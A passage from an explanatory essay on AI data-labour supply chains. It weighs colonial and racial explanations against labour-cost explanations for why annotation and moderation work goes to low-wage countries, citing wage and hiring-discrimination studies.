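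But Majorel's losses are weak evidence about labour standards in general. Ongaya required better treatment but also barred Meta from giving Majorel the work, which a law on sick pay or contract length would not do. Meta also kept sending Sama annotation work in Nairobi for almost four years after Motaung sued, and stopped within weeks of the reports about its smart glasses. The move to Ghana didn't end Meta's legal problems, since lawyers there were preparing claims for moderators by 2025.

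Work also leaves places where workers have hardly any rights. Scale AI shut workers in Kenya and Nigeria out of its platform even though it had not faced a case like Motaung's, and Venezuelans lost tasks although no regulator there was pressuring the platforms. Because their protections were weak, these workers had little recourse when they lost their jobs.

The garment industry offers better evidence, because researchers have followed individual factories. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), Harrison and Scorse found that campaigns against sweatshops in Indonesia in the 1990s raised wages considerably, with no significant fall in employment. However, profits and investment fell, and smaller factories were more likely to close. Data work may be easier to move than a factory, since a vendor needs only computers and a connection, but a lead firm can't move the moderation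 of Amharic or Hausa content to a country where few people speak those languages.

The risk of losing work also depends on which companies a rule covers. If Kenya alone requires longer contracts, a lead firm can avoid the cost by hiring a vendor in Ghana. The EU's supply-chain directive would still apply to the lead firm after that move, because it covers companies that sell in Europe, regardless of where they buy their labels.

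## Whether colonialism and race explain the hierarchy

When lead firms move data work, they usually move it from one low-wage country to another. Some scholars trace this pattern to colonial rule and the racial rankings that came with it. Others think any company looking for cheap labour, a suitable language and reliable internet connections would choose much the same places, whatever their history.

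### Theories that link AI to colonialism

The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used the term "coloniality" for colonial rankings of people, knowledge and work that outlasted colonial rule. He argued that European colonisers in the Americas assigned work by race, paying wages mainly to white people and forcing Indigenous people into serfdom and Africans into slavery. Much of this ranking survived independence. Quijano called this the "coloniality of power" and applied the idea to government, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge.

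Applied to AI, the theory is about who does the work and whose knowledge counts. Companies in rich countries buy minerals and data labels from former colonies but keep most of the profits, the secure jobs and the authority to set categories. Gonzalo, the Venezuelan whose understanding of anti-Latino hate speech was treated as an error, is an example of someone whose knowledge didn't count.

Couldry and Mejias (2024), in *Today's colonial data grab is deepening global inequalities*, call the collection of personal data "data colonialism" because companies treat human life as a free resource, much as European empires treated the land they seized. Their examples are a worker whose employer scores every movement, a child whose mistakes an education platform records, and a woman whose fitness app sells her data. The theory is mainly about people whose data companies collect, and all three of these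 people could live in London, so it does little to explain why annotators would be in one country rather than another.

Couldry and Mejias regard hidden work in the Global South as part of the same inequality. In *Interview with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias by Teresa Numerico*, they mention people in the Philippines who remove violent videos so that others don't have to see them. They also deny that there is a "one-to-one correspondence between the old colonialism and the new".

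*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) accepts that data work can bring economic development and flexible jobs, but argues that it also extracts knowledge and labour at very low pay. It points out that colonial history still affects how countries regulate labour, and that many data workers live in former colonies. The workers' location is weak evidence that colonialism explains the hierarchy, because most low-income countries are former colonies and almost any industry looking for cheap labour would employ many people there. The paper itself warns against dividing the world into "the West and the rest".

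Racial capitalism is the idea that capitalism depends on racial distinctions, which make it easier to take land and labour from some groups and to pay them less. Mohamed and colleagues use it mainly to discuss biased automated decisions. Applied to data work, the idea would mean that clients accept pay and conditions for African or South Asian workers that they would find shocking for white workers.

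El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, an AI security researcher, used the term "digital apartheid" in 2021 for the divide between people in Europe, the United States and Canada and everyone else. Timnit Gebru and colleagues later applied it to the Horn of Africa, where platforms moderate hate speech poorly while African moderators protect users elsewhere. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* adopts the term but names lower labour costs as the main reason companies send data work abroad. South African apartheid classified people by race in law, and data work has no equivalent. The comparison describes the separation between the two groups' lives better than it explains why companies hire where they do.

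### The case for an ordinary outsourcing explanation

Economists can explain much of the hierarchy without referring to colonialism. In their account, companies buy labour where it is cheap relative to its quality, and education, language and infrastructure determine which low-wage countries can supply it.

The best evidence that pay varies with a worker's country comes from freelancers, not data workers. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues, 2021) uses the profiles of 100,023 people on a large platform, from accountants to web developers. A worker's country accounted for almost a third of the variation in hourly wages, more than all the other observable characteristics combined. Indians earned on average a third as much as Americans.

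If one country's GDP per person was twice another's, its freelancers' wages were about 16% higher. Brinatti and colleagues found almost the same relationship among American states, even though the freelancers there had the same nationality.

The study also found that when a currency lost 10% of its value against the dollar, freelancers in that country lowered their dollar wages by about 2%. A devaluation makes local jobs worth less in dollars but doesn't change anyone's skill, race or passport, so this is strong evidence that online pay depends partly on workers' local alternatives. Pay also depends on competition, since freelancers cut their own wages by about 7% when their rivals' wages fell by 10%.

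Local wealth probably doesn't explain the whole wage gap between Indians and Americans. GDP per person in the United States is roughly 30 times India's at market exchange rates, and the ratio is smaller after adjusting for prices. The relationship that Brinatti and colleagues estimate would make American wages at most about twice as high as Indian ones, but they were three times as high. Differences in occupation and skill may account for the rest, and so may discrimination.

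This explanation also takes local wages as given. Mohamed and colleagues cite research by Bruhn and Gallego (2012) that links economic inequality today to colonial activity. If colonial rule made a country poorer, it helped lower wages there, even if the companies that hire its workers consider only wages.

### What each explanation predicts

The colonial explanation can mean, narrowly, that former colonies still work for the countries that ruled them. It can also mean, more broadly, that colonial rankings persist even when other powers are in charge, an idea called coloniality.

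| Question | Ties to a former ruler | Coloniality | Wages, skills and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies whom? | Former colonies supply the country that ruled them | Formerly colonised people supply whichever powers dominate | Low-wage countries with suitable workers supply any buyer |
| Who manages? | People from the former ruling country | People from high-ranking groups, even if others are equally qualified | Whoever has the skills and contacts at the lowest cost |
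| Does equal work earn equal pay? | No clear prediction | No, even if workers have similar alternatives | Only if workers have similar alternatives |

Coloniality and labour costs, as explanations, both predict low pay in Kenya, so low pay there doesn't help to choose between them. Cases where their predictions differ are more useful.

### Which countries supply which buyers

Madagascar fits the narrow version best. French companies buy from a former French colony, often through French-owned vendors, and Casilli and colleagues describe such links between French-speaking Africa and France as a direct copy of the colonial pattern. But Madagascar also has low wages, French-speaking graduates and tax breaks for exporters, so the labour-cost explanation also fits.

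The example of India and Pakistan suggests that sharing a language with employers can matter more than having been colonized by their country. Britain ruled both countries, which together supplied 26% of the freelancers in the study by Brinatti and colleagues. Only about 7% of the employers were British, while 53% were American. Britain was probably too small a market to buy most of their work. Ukraine, which was never a British or American colony, supplied another 6% of the freelancers.

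Venezuela doesn't fit the narrow version well. Spain ruled it until the early nineteenth century, but most of its data work goes to the United States. Casilli and colleagues call this a "Digital Monroe Doctrine", after the 1823 American declaration against further European colonisation in the Americas, which later US governments used to justify intervening in the region. American dominance fits the broader idea of coloniality, but the collapse of Venezuela's currency, not American dominance, can explain why so many Venezuelans started doing data work around 2018.

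Old imperial ties also do little to explain African data work for China and the Gulf. China never ruled the African countries that do this work, and foreign empires once controlled parts of China. Britain controlled the foreign affairs of what is now the United Arab Emirates until 1971. Casilli and colleagues conclude that the AI supply chain does not simply reproduce empire, and that historical and present-day influences matter equally. Nobody has measured the flows of work, so this equal weighting is a judgement rather than an estimate.

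Some countries' positions don't match their colonial past. Ethiopia was never a colony, apart from an Italian occupation in the 1930s and 1940s, but Ethiopians moderate posts and annotate data for foreign companies. Singapore and South Korea were colonies but now have many leading researchers. The racial ranking Quijano described put Europeans at the top, but more authors at the leading AI conference now work in China than in any other country.

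Supporters of the theory can reply that coloniality describes the world economy as a whole, not each country's past. This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test, because no trade route could contradict it if every case of poorer people working for richer ones counts as coloniality.

### Who manages the work

French clients leave few middle-management posts in Madagascar to local people, as both colonial explanations would predict. But a client may also want managers who know the product and can easily visit its engineers in Paris. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would need to compare the careers of French and Malagasy candidates with the same qualifications.

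Local ownership and management are more common elsewhere. Six of the 17 firms on the African map have their headquarters in Africa, and Indian entrepreneurs run several annotation companies. Even so, these firms usually follow instructions from foreign clients.

This dependence also exists outside the former colonies of Western Europe. Annotators in Bulgaria deferred to clients much as those in Argentina did, and Americans who work through platforms don't write the labeling rules either. Outsourcing alone may therefore explain why annotators have so little authority. Coloniality is more helpful in explaining the content of the rules, such as American racial categories that made little sense to Latin American workers.

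### Pay gaps and discrimination

Differences in local wages can produce a pay gap even if no client discriminates. To detect discrimination, researchers have to compare workers who offer the same skills at the same price. The best studies again cover freelancers, whose country and past ratings clients can usually see.

*Geographical Discrimination in Digital Labor Platforms* (Galperin and Greppi, 2017) examined 81,497 bids for 5,262 jobs on Nubelo, a Spanish-language platform. Most of the jobs were in software, design, writing and translation, or IT. Spaniards made up 37% of the workers but won 65% of the contracts from Spanish employers. Foreign workers, who were mostly Latin American, were 42% less likely to win a contract from a Spanish employer than Spaniards with similar bids, experience and feedback. Spaniards could also charge about 16% more.

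This fits poorly with the simplest version of each explanation. Most of these workers shared a language with their employers because of colonial rule, but that did not give them equal access to the jobs. The employers also did not simply choose the cheapest qualified person.

The foreign workers' disadvantage shrank when the platform verified more information about them or when the employer had already hired people from their country. Galperin and Greppi therefore think employers favored domestic workers because they used nationality as a rough guide to quality, which economists call statistical discrimination, rather than because they disliked foreigners. This is still unfair to a skilled worker who loses a job because of what the employer assumes about her compatriots. Colonial stereotypes could be one source of such assumptions, but the study didn't test where they came from.

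*Does Information Help or Hinder Job Applicants from Less Developed Countries* (Agrawal, Lacetera and Lyons) also found that freelancers from less developed countries were less likely to be hired. According to Galperin and Greppi, verified information about past work helped these freelancers most.

Employers can also draw wrong conclusions from experience. *Learning to hire?* analyses more than 26 million applications for 2.2 million jobs and finds that after a bad experience with one freelancer, employers became less likely to hire others from the same country. They avoided these countries more than the freelancers' observable abilities justified, and the freelancers they hired instead did not come from "better" countries.

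A low price can partly offset a weak reputation. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) made randomly chosen wage offers for 703 jobs on behalf of new freelancers, and low offers clearly improved their chances. Many beginners had wrongly feared that employers would see a low price as a sign of poor work. People in poor countries can therefore win jobs by undercutting others, which keeps their pay low even if employers have no prejudice against them.

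*Unmasking Hiring Bias* (2025) reports a strong advantage for American freelancers even when their profiles matched others in skills, other qualifications and pay. It also reports that Americans were more likely than Indians to get perfect ratings. The ratings are weaker evidence of bias because they may reflect real differences in the work or in how easily clients and freelancers communicated.

These studies are only a rough guide to data work. Employers on Nubelo had to discuss a job with the person they hired, which made nationality seem important to them. A client who buys a million image labels may never know who made them. Discrimination in data work is therefore more likely to occur through rules about which countries' workers can do a task. Many platforms have such rules, but some exist for ordinary reasons, such as when a task requires a local dialect or knowledge of a country's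 tax law.

### Evidence about race

Bias against a nationality is not the same as racial bias. For example, a Spanish employer who avoids Argentines may be passing over people of Spanish descent. Few studies of online work measure race separately, and most of those cover jobs where clients can see the worker.

*Platformization of Inequality* (2023) cites one such study, of online English teaching. Black teachers often got lower ratings because fewer new students requested them, and some parents expected a White teacher. The platform's apparently neutral rating system turned customers' prejudice into lower scores, which could then leave those teachers with even less work.

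Some platform workers describe similar treatment by clients. Twelve of the people Rahman and Sultana interviewed in Bangladesh reported strong racial discrimination in pay or communication. One said clients paid workers from other regions more for the same task, and another described rude clients who seemed to look down on South Asians. Some also thought platforms banned South Asian accounts more often.

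These accounts show that workers experience the market as racist, but not how much of the pay gap racism causes. The interviewees saw their own offers and heard about others', but couldn't compare whole groups of equally skilled workers. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) cites further evidence, including a study by Beerepoot and Lambregts that found a pattern of discrimination against foreign workers in online job adverts. That study, too, is about foreign status rather than race.

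Data work would suit an experiment, because vendors already measure accuracy. Researchers could show clients the same work records under different names and countries, then see whom they hired and how much they offered to pay. If clients preferred some names within the same country, differences in local wages couldn't explain the preference.

### Migrants and disadvantaged groups

Migrants offer another way to separate the effects of race and location. If only local wages matter, a Kenyan who moves to Chicago should earn as much for data work as an American with the same skills and legal rights. If racial or national rankings matter too, she may get lower pay or worse tasks.

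The research doesn't yet allow this comparison. Casilli and colleagues compare French data workers by sex, education and income, but not by race or migration.

Some vendors deliberately recruit migrants. The Bulgarian company that sorted faces by ethnicity hired refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and DignifAI in Colombia mainly employs Venezuelans. Both companies could treat their workers fairly and still benefit from discrimination elsewhere. A refugee may accept annotation work because other employers reject her or because the law limits the jobs she can take. Gray and Suri found that some Indians with disabilities turned to platform work because of discrimination and poor accessibility in ordinary jobs.

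### Inequality within the Global South

The North-South division hides large differences within poorer countries. In India, Muslim and Dalit factory workers wore cameras to train robots, while engineers in Bangalore designed software. Caste is much older than British rule, so colonialism can't have created it, though some historians argue that British censuses and laws made it more rigid. Labour costs can explain why a company wants cheap workers, but not why people from certain castes and religions have so few better options.

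There are also rankings between countries. Intermediaries in Morocco and Tunisia handle administration and management for European clients, while workers further south do the tasks. A vendor in Nairobi can recruit people from countries that are poorer or at war, and their right to stay in Kenya may depend on the job. Types of data work are ranked too. According to Casilli and colleagues, people who solve CAPTCHAs or produce fake likes, often in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, have lower status and pay than moderators.

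Governments in the South take part in these arrangements. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* reports that Kenya promotes outsourcing jobs at home and has also sent hundreds of thousands of workers abroad through recruitment agencies, some of which have been accused of exploitation. The African Content Moderators Union has been unable to register formally because of problems with the local authorities, and this also prevents it from getting independent funding. Foreign companies, which benefit from a weak union, are therefore not its only obstacle.

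Quijano's theory can account for local elites, since he argued that they kept colonial rankings in place after independence. It is less useful when reduced to a conflict between Northern companies and Southern workers. A Kenyan official who wants more outsourcing contracts and a Kenyan moderator who wants sick pay are both from the Global South, but their interests can be directly opposed.

### Where the explanations conflict

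The colonial and economic explanations are compatible when they explain different stages of the same process. Colonial rule spread French in Madagascar and English in India, and it probably helped make many countries poorer. Decades later, companies looked for cheap graduates who spoke those languages. A manager can choose a country for purely commercial reasons even if its wages are low partly because of colonial rule.

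The labour-cost and coloniality explanations differ on what would happen if wages became more equal. If labour costs explain the hierarchy, most of it should disappear as poorer countries gain better jobs. If coloniality explains it, clients in rich countries would still keep the authority and the best posts, and workers from lower-ranked groups would still have to prove themselves more than others.

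The two sides also suggest different remedies. Galperin and Greppi's results imply that verified work records could reduce discrimination, especially if workers could carry them between platforms. Mohamed and colleagues want AI developers to learn from the people their systems affect and to question whose knowledge they treat as universal. A verified record might help Gonzalo get more work, but it wouldn't let him correct a client's definition of hate speech.

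China's rise is hard to explain if colonial rankings are fixed. Western empires and Japan once dominated much of the country, but it has moved into the top layer of the AI workforce by training researchers and building its own lead firms. The hierarchy still exists there, since Chinese companies also depend on low-paid annotators, most of them probably Chinese. Keeping those annotators at the bottom doesn't require a colonial tie or a racial difference.
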